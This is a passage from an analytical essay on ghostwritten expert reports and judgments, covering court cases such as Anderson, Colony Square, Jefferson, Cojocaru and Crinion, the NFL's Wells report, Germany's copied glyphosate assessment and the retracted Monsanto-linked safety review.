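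Her best argument concerned settlements. Many cases settle soon after the two sides exchange reports, so nobody cross-examines the doctor. Blaneys' *'DIY': Experts Must Write Their Own Reports* (2017) quotes her asking about cases that had already settled on reports whose real authors remained unknown. Ontario's appeal court had accepted lawyers' help with party experts partly because it trusted cross-examination, which doesn't happen when a case settles first.

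Tahir (2017), in *Ghost Writing in Medical Reports*, complained that nobody had told the judge, MacLeod-Beliveau, about the appeal decision in Moore v. Getahun or asked her to consider the wider effects of such restrictions. This is a fair criticism of how the lawyers argued the case. But Moore concerned lawyers who comment on a doctor's draft, while MacLeod-Beliveau was worried about people who write the report in the doctor's place.

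Lawyers disagree about what she ordered. According to Lerners, she also required the doctors to do all the research and review all the records alone. Tahir says she declined to adopt that wording and required only that the doctors follow the rules, write the reports themselves and show Kushnir's records to nobody except the defence lawyers. Law Times' *Condition imposed on examining doctors to author own reports* is closer to Lerners' account, but adds that she later allowed the doctors to use administrative staff, and a psychometrist to run psychological tests. Kushnir had to pay $776 of a $3,107 cancellation fee for a missed examination.

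The Blaneys article describes the same problem with an engineer its author, a lawyer, had hired. The report was so badly written that the lawyer asked the engineer whether he had written it himself. The engineer assured him that he had, but the invoice later showed that a junior colleague had done almost all the work.

Setting a condition before the examination takes little effort, and if the doctor follows it, nobody has to undergo a second examination. But none of the conditions Tahir lists includes a penalty, so a doctor who secretly broke them might face no consequences unless the case reached trial.

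### Automatic exclusion or proof of harm

Automatic exclusion deters doctors more than a rule that makes the opponent prove harm. Under California's rule, a doctor who uses an undisclosed helper risks the whole fee, however good the report is. The judge only has to find out who did the work, which a deposition or an invoice can reveal. If the opponent had to prove harm, a doctor with a competent ghostwriter would have much less to fear, because a plausible report gives little sign of what a different author would have written.

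Injured workers bear much of the harm when evaluators don't do the work themselves. CompFox's *Allen, Melanie vs. Stockton Unified School District* (2020) describes an evaluator who claimed to have reviewed all the medical records personally, until a deposition revealed that a third party had done it. The board cancelled the award and sent the case back for a new evaluation and possible retrial, so Allen had to start again because of the evaluator's false claim.

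A new examination also can't recreate the old one, because the second doctor sees the injury years later, when the worker may have recovered, got worse or had another accident. Cancelling the first doctor's fee does nothing for the worker, since the saving goes to the insurer. An insurer that dislikes a report therefore has reason to look for a breach of section 4628, which can get rid of both the report and the bill.

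Requiring proof of harm protects workers from losing a good report over a breach that made no difference. But it is unfair when a party has concealed its drafting, because the victim must then prove the effect of something the other side hid. Section 4062.3 seems the best model for such cases. The wronged party doesn't have to prove harm, can keep the report if starting again would be worse, and can recover its costs. The offender can't use its own misconduct to escape an unfavorable report. This remedy can still hurt bystanders. In Suon, a second insurer complained that it would suffer for what the first had done.

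The choice is harder when neither side did anything wrong and the evaluating doctor handed work to an outside firm. Often one side will want to keep the report and the other will want to replace it. If the firm only summarised the records, the judge could order the doctor to read the originals, at the doctor's own expense, and confirm or change the conclusions. This remedy is imperfect because doctors who have already signed an opinion may be reluctant to change it. If somebody else wrote the conclusions, the worker has never received the neutral opinion required by law, and a new examination is probably worth the delay.

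## When courts let a party-drafted document stand

California throws out an evaluator's report if someone else drafted the conclusions, but appeal courts usually let a judgment stand even when the winning side's lawyers wrote most of it. There are many cases on this, partly because the losing side can easily compare a judgment with the winner's written arguments. Courts in the main American, Canadian and English cases agree that heavy copying is bad practice, but they differ on how much the losing side must prove before they will cancel the judgment.

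### When the other side could respond

In 1975 Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, applied to run the recreation programme in Bessemer City, North Carolina. A committee of four men and one woman chose a 24-year-old man who had recently graduated, and Anderson sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum explaining why she had won and asked her lawyer to write more detailed findings to match. The city objected in detail to the lawyer's draft, and the lawyer answered the objections. The judge then issued the final findings, which differed considerably from the draft in organisation and content.

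A federal appeal court thought this procedure justified a closer look at the evidence, and it reversed the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court then ruled for Anderson in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). An appeal court normally lets a trial judge's findings of fact stand unless they are "clearly erroneous", meaning that it is firmly convinced the judge made a mistake. The justices held that the same test applies when a party drafted the findings, even if the judge copied them word for word. They also criticised such copying and warned that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate.

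An appeal court must leave plausible findings alone, even if it would have weighed the evidence differently, so the winner's draft gets a lot of protection. Appeal courts defer to trial judges because trial judges hear the witnesses and have experience in deciding facts, which are poor reasons to defer to a lawyer's account. The U.S. Supreme Court saw no such problem in Anderson's case, because the judge had provided the framework, considered the city's objections and changed the draft. Given those facts, the Court didn't need to decide what happens when a judge copies every word, although courts still quote the justices' comments on that question.

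The chance to respond helped because the city's lawyers had the draft, knew who had written it and could tell the judge which sentences went too far. Chevron could also respond to the Cabrera report, but for two years it had to do so without proof that the plaintiffs' consultants had written it. A party must know who wrote a ghostwritten document to have a fair chance to respond to it.

### When the judge asked for the draft in private

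Colony Square was a property development in Atlanta worth well over $100 million. Its owner had been in bankruptcy proceedings since 1975, and Prudential, an insurance company, wanted to take it over. On 22 June 1984 the bankruptcy judge, Hugh Robinson, held a hearing on Prudential's request. Later that day he phoned Prudential's lead lawyer, said that Prudential would win, outlined the order he wanted and asked the lawyer to draft it. The lawyer's firm delivered a draft that evening, and Robinson signed it after minor typographical corrections.

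Prudential's lawyers secretly drafted at least two more decisions that year for Judge Robinson, who had been phoning them privately. In one, he rejected the owner's request that he step down for bias.

The owner found out months later and asked for the orders to be cancelled and Robinson to be disqualified. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *In Re Colony Square Co* (1986), it also wanted the bankruptcy court to reconsider everything from scratch and its legal fees to be paid. The district court made Robinson answer written questions and held a five-day hearing, but denied every request. The Eleventh Circuit's *In re Colony Square Company* (1987) affirmed, so the ghostwritten orders stood.

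The appeal judges strongly disapproved of what Robinson had done. They said that a party who secretly drafts an order gets an extra chance to argue its case and is overwhelmingly tempted to exaggerate. They also thought that writing forces a judge to work through the difficult issues. Even so, they would cancel such orders only if the process had been "fundamentally unfair". They decided it had not been, because Robinson had firmly made up his mind before he phoned the lawyers and the owner had had plenty of chances to argue its case. The district court had also reviewed the orders independently and found them legally correct.

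It is hard to give much weight to the claim that Robinson had already decided, because the evidence for it came from Robinson himself and the lawyers who wrote for him, all of whom had an obvious interest in saying so. Even if it is true, a judge who has decided who should win has not necessarily decided every fact and reason in a long opinion. The appeal court in Anderson's case had treated the request for findings after announcing the winner as part of the problem.

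The independent review is a much better reason. A court with no stake in the outcome had gone over the orders again, knowing who had drafted them. The "cleansing" experts in Ecuador did not know who had drafted the Cabrera report when they reviewed it.

A federal district court in Illinois was less lenient than the Eleventh Circuit. In the Wisconsin Steel case (1985), it cancelled ghostwritten orders and disqualified the bankruptcy judge. The judge's views were still tentative when the drafts arrived, so the drafts might have influenced him, and there was no evidence that he had done his own analysis.

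A Georgia court sentenced Lawrence Jefferson to death for killing a co-worker on a fishing trip. A car had run over Jefferson's head when he was two. Gary Dudley, the psychologist who examined him before the trial, recommended testing for brain damage in his written report, but Jefferson's lawyers never arranged it. They later said Dudley had told them that further investigation might be a waste of time. Dudley swore that he had never said this. Jefferson's claim that his lawyers had been inadequate depended heavily on whether the court believed Dudley or the lawyers.

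The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010) recounts that, after hearing this evidence, the state judge privately asked the state's lawyers to write the state court's opinion. Jefferson said that nobody had told him about the request or asked him for a draft, and the state did not dispute this. The state's lawyers wrote that Dudley had led the trial lawyers to think more investigation would be pointless, and the judge adopted their draft word for word. The opinion even discussed statements by a witness who had never testified.

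Georgia's highest court upheld the decision. When Jefferson went to the federal courts, a statute required them to presume that the state court's findings were correct unless one of eight exceptions applied. The Eleventh Circuit considered only whether the evidence fairly supported the findings, and then felt "duty-bound" to accept them, although lawyers for the state, Jefferson's opponent, had written them.

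In May 2010 the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the Eleventh Circuit's judgment and sent the case back. It told the lower courts to decide whether the state court's findings should be presumed correct, since some exceptions to that presumption concern unfair procedure. It did not vacate the state court's opinion or Jefferson's death sentence, and it expressed no view on whether, if the findings were true, his lawyers had been inadequate.

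The justices also said they had never decided whether a judge may lawfully adopt a party's draft if the judge requested it in private, if the other side had no chance to respond, or if the draft contains signs that the judge didn't read it. They left this open, partly because it was unclear what had happened in the state court. For example, the two sides disagreed about whether Jefferson had been given a chance to respond to the final order.

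Jefferson therefore requires a federal court to consider whether the procedure was fair before presuming that the findings are correct, but it does not ban privately drafted findings. A judge could treat a neutral expert's report similarly, keeping it in evidence but no longer giving it extra weight until someone independent had checked the disputed facts.

### When most of the judgment is copied

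The Canadian and English cases involve less secrecy, because the judges copied from closing arguments that the other side already knew about.

Monica Cojocaru's uterus ruptured while she was in labour at a British Columbia hospital in 2001, and her son Eric suffered brain damage. After a 30-day trial, the judge held three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for about $4 million. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), the judge copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs (about 87%) almost word for word from the Cojocarus' written argument, without saying so. He wrote 40 himself, and the other seven were a mixture.

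The province's appeal court ordered a new trial by two votes to one. The majority thought copying on this scale was strong evidence that the judge had not reached his own conclusions. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013).

Canadian courts presume that a judge acted with integrity and impartiality. To overcome that presumption, the losing side needs "cogent evidence" that would convince a reasonable person who knows the relevant facts that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently. The Supreme Court of Canada discouraged extensive copying but held that a lack of originality is not enough to overcome the presumption, because a judge's job is to decide the case, not to write original prose. Ngariss' *Decision-writing based on submissions from parties* (2013) points out that the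 ruling leaves room for an extreme case in which copying alone would be enough.

The Canadian judges found several signs that the trial judge had thought about the case. He had rejected some of the Cojocarus' arguments and accepted some of the defendants'. He had also stated his final conclusions in his own words and changed the amount of damages.

But they then dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants because the trial judge had made serious mistakes. For example, he had blamed the nurse, and therefore the hospital, for reacting too slowly to signs of the rupture, although the evidence showed that nobody could have delivered Eric in time to prevent the damage. One doctor remained liable for the full amount because she had not properly explained the risk of a rupture to Eric's mother.

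The copying may not be to blame for these mistakes, since judges who write every word themselves also make mistakes about what caused an injury. The result helps explain why appeal courts can tolerate copying. A losing party can ask other judges to check the reasoning, whoever wrote it. A party that loses because of a neutral expert's report can also appeal, but the appeal judges will seldom redo the engineering or medical analysis.

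The copied share was even higher in Crinion v IG Markets. IG Markets, a trading firm, sued a father and son over losses of more than €2 million on contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements. The son said his father had opened the accounts without his permission, and the father said a company had done the trading. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013), the judge wrote his judgment by editing the Word file of the closing argument by IG's barrister. The Crinions showed that 94% of the judgment's content came from that file. The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses* adds that their appeal challenged only how the judge had put his judgment together, not the underlying claims.

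The English appeal judges strongly criticised the judgment. Lord Justice Underhill called it "thoroughly bad practice" to base an entire judgment on one side's argument in this way, and said he had never seen it done before. Sir Stephen Sedley said that the main purpose of a judgment is arguably to explain to the losers why they lost. The court still dismissed the appeal, because just about enough of the judgment was the judge's own material to suggest that he had considered the Crinions' defences.

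New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013) summarises the resulting rule. A judge may make extensive use of a lawyer's text, with proper acknowledgement, but must make clear that the judge considered the other side's case and used independent judgment. Chong (2022), in *Justice Shortchanged?*, doubts that acknowledgement solves the problem when a judgment reproduces a significant amount of one side's text. That seems right, because the losing side can know who wrote the text and still not know why its own arguments failed.

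Although it looks fairer, copying equally from both sides can be worse than copying from one, because it can leave readers unable to tell which arguments the judge accepted or why. In University of Alberta v Chang, the trial-level judgments consisted of passages pasted from both parties' written arguments. ABlawg (2012) reports that Alberta's appeal court sent the disputes back for new argument and a new hearing.

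| Case | How much the judge copied | Did the losing side see the text first? | What the challenger had to show | What the higher court ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | The substance of a draft, with considerable changes | Yes, and it objected | A clear error in the findings | Trial judge's decision upheld |
| Colony Square | All of one order except typographical corrections, and at least two more drafted by the same firm | No | A fundamentally unfair process | Ghostwritten orders left in place |
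| Jefferson | All of it | Disputed | One of eight exceptions to the presumption that the findings were correct | Lower courts to reconsider whether the presumption applied |
| Cojocaru | 321 of 368 paragraphs, about 87% | Yes, as closing argument | Cogent evidence that the judge did not decide independently | Judgment not set aside for copying, but four defendants cleared because of other errors |
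| Crinion | 94% | Yes, as closing argument | That the judge did not appear to have considered both sides | Appeal dismissed |

### Whether copying proves that the neutral did not think

Heavy copying is some evidence that a judge didn't think about the case, because careless judges are more likely to copy, but it isn't proof. A judge who studied the evidence for a month and agreed with one side about everything could sign the same text as a judge who had read nothing.

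The context is usually better evidence than the percentage of copied words. In Jefferson, the reference to a witness who had never testified suggests that the judge did not check the draft against the evidence, and perhaps did not read it. Michael Justice, the patent expert whose lawyers wrote his report, couldn't explain the legal concept on which his conclusions depended.

Small changes to the draft can also prove less than courts assume. The Supreme Court of Canada treated the trial judge's disagreements with the Cojocarus as a sign that he had considered the whole case. That inference is reasonable for the issues on which he disagreed with them, but weaker for those on which he copied their submissions, since someone can reject one bad argument and accept the rest without much thought. A party could even stage the disagreement, as the plaintiffs in Ecuador did with Cabrera.

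The presumption of integrity is reasonable for judges. If a high percentage of copied text were enough to overturn a judgment, many losing parties would count copied paragraphs, and courts would have to investigate judges' private thinking. York University also defends copying as a way to save time in overloaded courts, but mentions the objection that clients then pay their lawyers to write what a publicly funded judge should have written.

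Neutral experts have a much weaker claim to the same presumption. A judge's main job is to choose between arguments that the parties make openly, so a judgment that resembles the better argument is unsurprising. Courts appoint a neutral expert to provide analysis that comes from neither side. Lawyers can also ask an expert how they reached a conclusion, at least in systems that allow questioning, but they can very rarely ask a judge.

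A fairer rule for experts would put the burden of proof on whoever kept the drafting secret. Once the opponent shows that an interested party secretly wrote some of the findings, the expert or the drafter would have to prove, from notes, calculations or early drafts, that the expert did the analysis independently.

The Colony Square and Jefferson cases suggest that courts should care more about whether the drafting was secret than about how much of the text a party wrote. Secret drafting denies the opponent a chance to correct the text before anyone relies on it. Judges who copy from closing arguments are trusted mainly because they have normally heard the other side's answer, and secrecy removes that reason for trust. The judgment against Chevron had this problem too, since it contained text from documents that the plaintiffs had never filed.

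### The Wells report and a promise nobody had made

All these disputes concern judges, who must be impartial by law. The National Football League's 2015 investigation of the quarterback Tom Brady raised the question of what happens when an organisation calls a report independent but never promised anyone that it would be.

In January 2015 Brady's team, the New England Patriots, won a playoff game in which officials found that the team's footballs were underinflated, which can make them easier to grip. The league announced that Theodore Wells, an outside lawyer, would investigate together with the league's general counsel, Jeff Pash. The league described their report as independent. Wells concluded that two Patriots employees had probably deflated the balls on purpose, and that Brady had probably been at least generally aware of it. The league suspended Brady for four games.

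Brady appealed to the league's commissioner, Roger Goodell, whom the collective agreement between the league and the players' union allowed to hear such appeals himself. The union asked to question Pash, but Goodell refused, saying Pash had not played a substantive part in the investigation. Wells then testified at the hearing that Pash had commented on a draft of the report. Goodell upheld the suspension in July.

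Judge Richard Berman of the federal district court in Manhattan cancelled the suspension in September 2015, partly because the arbitrator had refused to let the union question Pash. American courts can cancel an arbitrator's decision if the arbitrator unfairly refused to hear important evidence. The league had publicly named Pash as a leader of the investigation. Berman reasoned that Pash was in the best position to describe the league's editing of a supposedly independent report, and that Brady could not properly test the report's independence without his testimony. Berman also cancelled the suspension because he thought Brady had not had adequate notice of the possible punishment or fair access to the investigation's files.

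In April 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed Berman's decision by two votes to one and reinstated the suspension. The majority said that arbitrators have wide discretion over which witnesses to hear. It also noted that the collective agreement did not require an independent investigation, so the league could have used its own staff throughout. And Goodell had made clear that the report's independence was not material to his decision, so Pash's testimony had little value. Judge Robert Katzmann dissented, objecting mainly to other parts of Goodell's decision.

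The agreement gave Brady a right to a hearing but let the league's own commissioner run it, and did not promise a neutral investigator. The union had accepted these terms in negotiations, so the Second Circuit's result is defensible, though unsatisfying. Because the union couldn't question Pash, we can't tell from the case whether he corrected a few dates or changed the conclusions.

The decision supports the view that a claim of independence has legal force only if a rule or contract gives it that force. The earlier cases fit this view, since Cabrera had sworn an oath and California's evaluators were bound by a statute. The league's public description of the Wells report as independent may have misled fans, but it gave Brady no right to an independent investigator.

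The Brady case was about the procedure the league owed a player under a contract, so it does not show that an organisation can safely call any report independent. The court did not decide what might happen if an investor or customer lost money by relying on a false claim of independence. The general law on fraud or misleading statements might give that investor or customer a remedy.

The majority also accepted Goodell's statement that the report's independence was immaterial. If he had written that he believed Wells because the report was independent, the union would have had a much better argument for questioning Pash. Courts should be as wary of statements like Goodell's as of the Lago Agrio court's claim that it ignored the Cabrera report.

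People who want an independent report should therefore negotiate for one before the investigation starts. The players' union could have asked for a clause that required the investigator to disclose every comment the league made on a draft and let the player question whoever made it. The league might well have refused, but then nobody would have had much reason to treat the report as independent.

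## Regulators' assessments copied from the applicant

A regulator deciding whether to approve a product usually starts from a file the manufacturer has written. The law generally makes the manufacturer pay for the safety tests, so it is normal for the manufacturer to supply the data and argue its case. The problem starts when the regulator repeats the manufacturer's evaluation as its own. Unlike a lawsuit, a pesticide application has no opposing party, so the public relies on the regulator to question the manufacturer's claims.

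### How Germany assessed glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, the weedkiller Monsanto introduced in 1974. The European Union approves such substances for limited periods. When an approval comes up for renewal, a member state called the rapporteur writes the first assessment. Germany was the rapporteur for glyphosate. Its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the chapters on human health, and its environment agency, UBA, reviewed the published studies on environmental effects. According to BfR, the applicants were a coalition called the Glyphosate Task Force, which submitted the legally required documents. Monsanto led the coalition.

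The application contained the companies' own unpublished studies and a review of the published literature. BfR did no experiments, because EU procedure leaves those to the applicant. It checked the application, wrote its part of the renewal report and sent it to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA invited public comments, reviewed the report with experts from the other member states and published its own conclusion for the European Commission.

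In March 2015 IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. BfR had concluded that it was not carcinogenic. Part of the difference had an innocent explanation, since IARC considers only published studies and BfR had also seen the companies' unpublished ones. But an article in The Guardian that May suggested that the Task Force had written much of BfR's evaluation. Germany's agriculture ministry replied that the chapters on the scientific literature contained only assessments by BfR staff.

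### What the 2019 study counted as copying

Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019), in *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, checked the ministry's claim by comparing the renewal report with the application. Stefan Weber is a plagiarism researcher, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden is a biochemist at the Austrian environmental group Global 2000 who had already accused BfR, in a book, of copying. Nine members of the European Parliament from the Socialist, Green and Left groups commissioned the work, so it was not neutral either. But they published all the passages they had classified, so anyone can repeat the comparison, and two outside plagiarism experts checked samples.

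They first used a program called WCopyfind to find matching text. Then they read the matches and asked whether BfR had presented somebody else's words as its own. They did not count copied text as plagiarism if BfR had named the source. The percentages are shares of the characters in each part.

| Part of the report | Responsible authority | Text also in the application | Text classed as plagiarism |
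|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own studies on health | BfR | 81.4% | None |
| Published studies on health | BfR | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Published studies on the environment | UBA | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Summary and proposed decision | Several German authorities | 11.4% | No overall figure, but nearly all in BfR's sections |

The part with the most copying contained no plagiarism by this definition. BfR had announced that it would keep the companies' descriptions of their own studies and add its comments in italics, and it did so.

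BfR treated the published literature differently. The application gave 58 published studies a Klimisch rating, a reliability score that runs from 1 (reliable without restriction) to 4 (not assignable). BfR's report repeated all 58 ratings with the same scores and remarks. About 94% of the report's 46-page chapter on whether glyphosate damages DNA was copied from a literature review by Larry Kier, whose name BfR left out. The application attributed one comment to two Monsanto scientists, John Acquavella and Donna Farmer. BfR's chapter on cancer printed it under the heading "Additional comments".

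BfR had even copied most of its explanation of how it assessed the literature. This text described Monsanto's method in the application, but the report put it under a heading that called it the rapporteur's approach. BfR also changed one sentence to say that the rapporteur's comments would follow each rating. The applicants had written 22 of the 30 comments that followed, but the report did not attribute these to them.

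This misled at least one expert reader. In September 2015 the epidemiologist Eberhard Greiser told the German parliament that BfR had obviously falsified the contents of several cancer studies. He seems not to have realised that the passages he objected to came from the companies.

### What BfR checked and what readers could see

BfR never seriously disputed that its report contained the applicants' text. Its September 2017 press release, *Glyphosate assessment*, called including such text after critical review "a standard and recognised practice" and pointed out that the EU had approved more than 450 other pesticide substances by the same procedure. BfR's *Unabhängigkeit und Qualitätssicherung der Europäischen Glyphosat-Bewertung* (2019) gives a fuller defence. EU law requires the rapporteur to check all the applicant's information for plausibility and correctness. A rapporteur that agrees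 with a summary or evaluation may put it straight into the report, and BfR saw no scientific need to paraphrase descriptions that were already correct.

Some evidence supports the claim that this was normal. In December 2018 the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk examined 25 other applications for renewal and found unattributed copying in 15 of the official assessments. EFSA replied that its task was to review the manufacturer's assessment and "not to rewrite everything". But the procedure did not force BfR to copy, since UBA worked on the same substance from the same application, described its method in its own words and gave each study its own score.

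BfR said that it checked by reading the original studies, searching for literature the applicants had missed, and deleting or replacing false statements. It certainly did some of this, since the report includes studies published after the application, and BfR went back to the original studies after IARC's decision.

The 58 identical ratings still make it hard to believe that BfR formed its own view of each published study. The application rated every study that linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, as not reliable. Careful reviewers could have agreed with all these ratings, but they would probably have changed a score or at least a remark somewhere. The copied account of the method adds to this doubt, though neither it nor the identical ratings prove that nobody read the studies.

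BfR's checking failed most clearly in a chapter that it had openly said was copied. According to the application, a 2009 study showed that glyphosate did not cause cancer in mice, and BfR agreed in its italicised comment. In March 2015, just after IARC's decision, BfR revised the comment to report malignant lymphomas in none of the untreated mice and in one, two and five mice at rising doses, but said the difference was not statistically significant. Five months later it acknowledged that the increase with dose was significant. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden count eight significant tumour increases that BfR eventually confirmed in the mouse studies, seven of which it had first missed because it relied on the companies' statistics. BfR dismissed the increases as chance findings and did not change its conclusion.

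Because the text was attributed, readers of that chapter could be suspicious of it. It was still wrong, and someone had to redo the statistics.

BfR also argued that readers could always tell its views from the applicants'. BfR's *Glyphosate* mentions its comments in italics and adds that its independent health assessment was in Volume 1, the summary. The members of parliament who had commissioned the study replied, in an open letter from Maria Noichl MEP to BfR, that the italics appeared only in the chapters on the companies' own studies, where nobody had alleged plagiarism. José Tarazona, the head of EFSA's pesticides unit, had made the same mistake when he defended the report in the European Parliament. He later told German television, also wrongly, that Volume 1 contained no copied text.

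BfR then claimed that the 2019 study showed it had written about 90% of the decisive chapter itself. The study doesn't support this. The 11.4% in the table covers the whole summary volume, including sections by other authorities, while according to the letter, almost half of the section on non-Hodgkin lymphoma was plagiarised.

Finally, BfR argued that the report was an internal draft, so the standards for scientific publications did not apply. Seed World's *European Assessment Of Glyphosate Is Quality-Assured And Independent* (2019) reprints a BfR statement that the final document was EFSA's conclusion of 2015. According to Agence Europe's *PEST special committee on evaluation of pesticides suggests no longer allowing industry*, BfR's president, Andreas Hensel, told a parliamentary committee that the report was "not the BfR's report but that of the member states and of EFSA". The complaint,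 however, was about whose judgement the report contained, which matters just as much in an official draft, even if academic rules on originality are a poor fit for administrative documents. The reviewers at EFSA and in other countries also needed to know whether BfR had rated a study itself or only accepted the manufacturer's rating.

### The approval and the reform that followed

Glyphosate kept its approval despite the copying. The Commission dismissed the copying claims in September 2017, according to a headline cited in GMWatch's *Expert reports suggest agencies did not examine the original studies*. That December, it renewed the approval for five years. For the next renewal, France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden shared the role of rapporteur. EFSA published its conclusion in July 2023, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years that November.

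The best defence of the 2017 decision is that it did not depend on the copied chapters. According to BfR, the decisive document on cancer was an addendum that it wrote after IARC's classification and that experts from the member states and several international bodies discussed. This is more convincing than the Lago Agrio court's claim to have ignored the Cabrera report, because the addendum exists and corrects some of the applicants' errors. Still, BfR wrote both the original assessment and the addendum, and would have been embarrassed to admit in the addendum that it had been wrong to trust the original.

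BfR also lists eight authorities worldwide that reached the same conclusion, but not all of them started afresh. The European Chemicals Agency, for example, worked from another BfR report, although it added its own statistical and epidemiological research. The agreement is good evidence that glyphosate would still have been approved with better drafting, but it is weaker evidence than eight separate investigations would be.

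In January 2019 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for an end to plagiarism in these assessments and for clear marking of all citations. BfR said it had already changed how it presented its work to avoid misunderstandings, but had not changed its way of checking.

Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 was the binding reform and has applied since March 2021. Companies must now notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application, so they can't quietly drop one with an unwelcome result. EFSA publishes the supporting studies, apart from confidential details, and asks outsiders whether other relevant data exist. In exceptional cases of serious controversy, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission studies that verify the evidence. In 2017, BfR had itself called for more openness about the original data.

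The regulation addresses secret evidence more than secret drafting. It doesn't require a regulator to mark every passage it takes from an applicant. But publishing the application makes copying much easier to find. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden needed little more than a published application and a text-matching program to find it.

### The Williams, Kroes and Munro review

Part of the copied text cited another ghostwritten work, a review of glyphosate's safety that Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro had published in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* in 2000. Kier's chapter on DNA damage cited the review. An earlier opinion by Weber, available from the campaign group WeMove.EU, shows that BfR copied a passage containing Kier's citation, again without naming Kier.

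A 2000 review concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. None of its three authors worked for Monsanto. In 2017 an American court handling claims by cancer patients unsealed some of Monsanto's emails. In one from February 2015, the Monsanto scientist William Heydens suggested saving money on a new paper by having company staff write it, after which the outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way. Briefly's *Science journal retracts study on safety of Monsanto's Roundup*, a digest of press coverage, describes another email, which praised several Monsanto scientists for their hard work on the 2000 review.

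Heydens described the arrangement in an offhand remark fifteen years later, and Monsanto denied ghostwriting. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, found no evidence of it after a quick review in 2017. The published paper thanked Monsanto scientists by name, so readers knew that the company had helped, but they could not have known that it might have written the text. The emails make it very likely that Monsanto drafted a substantial part of the paper, but they do not show which passages its staff wrote.

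The journal's co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, retracted the paper in late 2025. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes his concerns about "the independence and accountability of the authors". Nestle (2026) reproduces more of his reasons, including that Monsanto might have made undisclosed payments to the authors, and that it was unclear which parts Monsanto's employees had written and how far they had influenced the conclusions. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* reports that he also objected that the paper's cancer assessment relied only on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other long-term studies. He took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

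Alexander Kaurov and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes had published a study of the paper's influence, *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper*, a few months earlier. They found that the paper was among the most cited 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate, that government documents cited it, and that people kept citing it after 2017, often without mentioning the emails. This shows that the paper reached regulators, but not that any regulator would have decided differently without it, because official assessments cite many papers that have little effect on the result.

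Regulators have mostly said that the review did not influence their assessments. EFSA stated in 2017 that ghostwriting of the review would not have altered its assessment, and BfR said in 2019 that it had relied on the original studies. After the retraction, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reportedly told journalists that it had never based a regulatory conclusion on the review. In a 2026 paper, Angelo Moretto and Alan Boobis argued that the retraction did not affect the 2016 evaluation by the UN's expert panel on pesticide residues. There is no clear sign that any regulator has changed its view of glyphosate because of the retraction. The EPA was already reviewing the substance again because a federal appeals court had, in 2022, cancelled the human-health part of its previous decision.

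### Retraction as a remedy

Retraction is the scientific counterpart of exclusion. The retracted paper normally stays online with a label, and other scientists should stop treating it as reliable. A retraction doesn't bind regulators, and nobody has to tell people who relied on the paper earlier that it has been retracted.

Sixty-six scientists and others have asked the journal to reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error and proved no fraud. The missing long-term studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not hand them over, and the retracted paper disclosed this. They complain that the retraction came eight years after the emails became public, when two of the paper's authors were dead. They also say that van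 den Berg apparently never contacted the Monsanto scientists named in the paper, who could have explained what they did.

The editorial's explanation for the missing studies seems fair, but its claim that later independent work confirmed the review is weaker than it looks. It cites a 2015 paper by Helmut Greim, who also signed the editorial, and BfR lists that paper among the so-called "Monsanto papers". It also cites a 2016 article by four "independent expert panels". Gary Williams was the lead author, and another author was John Acquavella, one of the two Monsanto scientists whose comment BfR had copied without naming them. The regulators' assessments support the claim better than these two publications do.

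Their main argument is that nobody should retract a paper whose science is sound. That would be persuasive for a paper reporting an experiment, because other scientists could check the data or repeat the work. But a review article offers its authors' judgement about other people's data. If a manufacturer secretly supplied that judgement, readers were misled about whose judgement they were reading, even if every number was right.

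A correction naming the real authors might have been enough in 2000, when everyone involved could still explain who had written what. By 2025 it was much harder to find out, and Williams, the only surviving author, had not answered van den Berg's questions. Van den Berg should still have asked Monsanto's scientists. But when people conceal who wrote a paper, it is reasonable to hold uncertainty about its authorship against them, and the same should apply to a court's expert.

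### When the applicant may openly write the statement

American environmental law deals with the same temptation differently. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must publish an environmental impact statement before approving a project with significant effects, such as a pipeline or a large power line. The company proposing the project usually knows most about it and has the money to pay for the research.

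In Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission (1972), New York's state power authority wanted to run a high-voltage line through a rural county. The commission checked the form of the power authority's environmental statement and circulated it, planning to write its own only after the hearings. The Second Circuit held that the commission had "abdicated a significant part of its responsibility" and had to produce its own statement before the hearings. The court warned that an applicant's statement would probably rest on "self-serving assumptions", but it did not stop work on the rest of the power project.

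Nobody was deceived about who wrote this statement, and local opponents could respond to it at the hearings. The court thought this was not enough, partly because such opponents often lack the money and technical knowledge to challenge the applicant's analysis. The chance to respond, which did much to protect party-drafted judgments, is therefore a weaker safeguard when only one side can afford experts.

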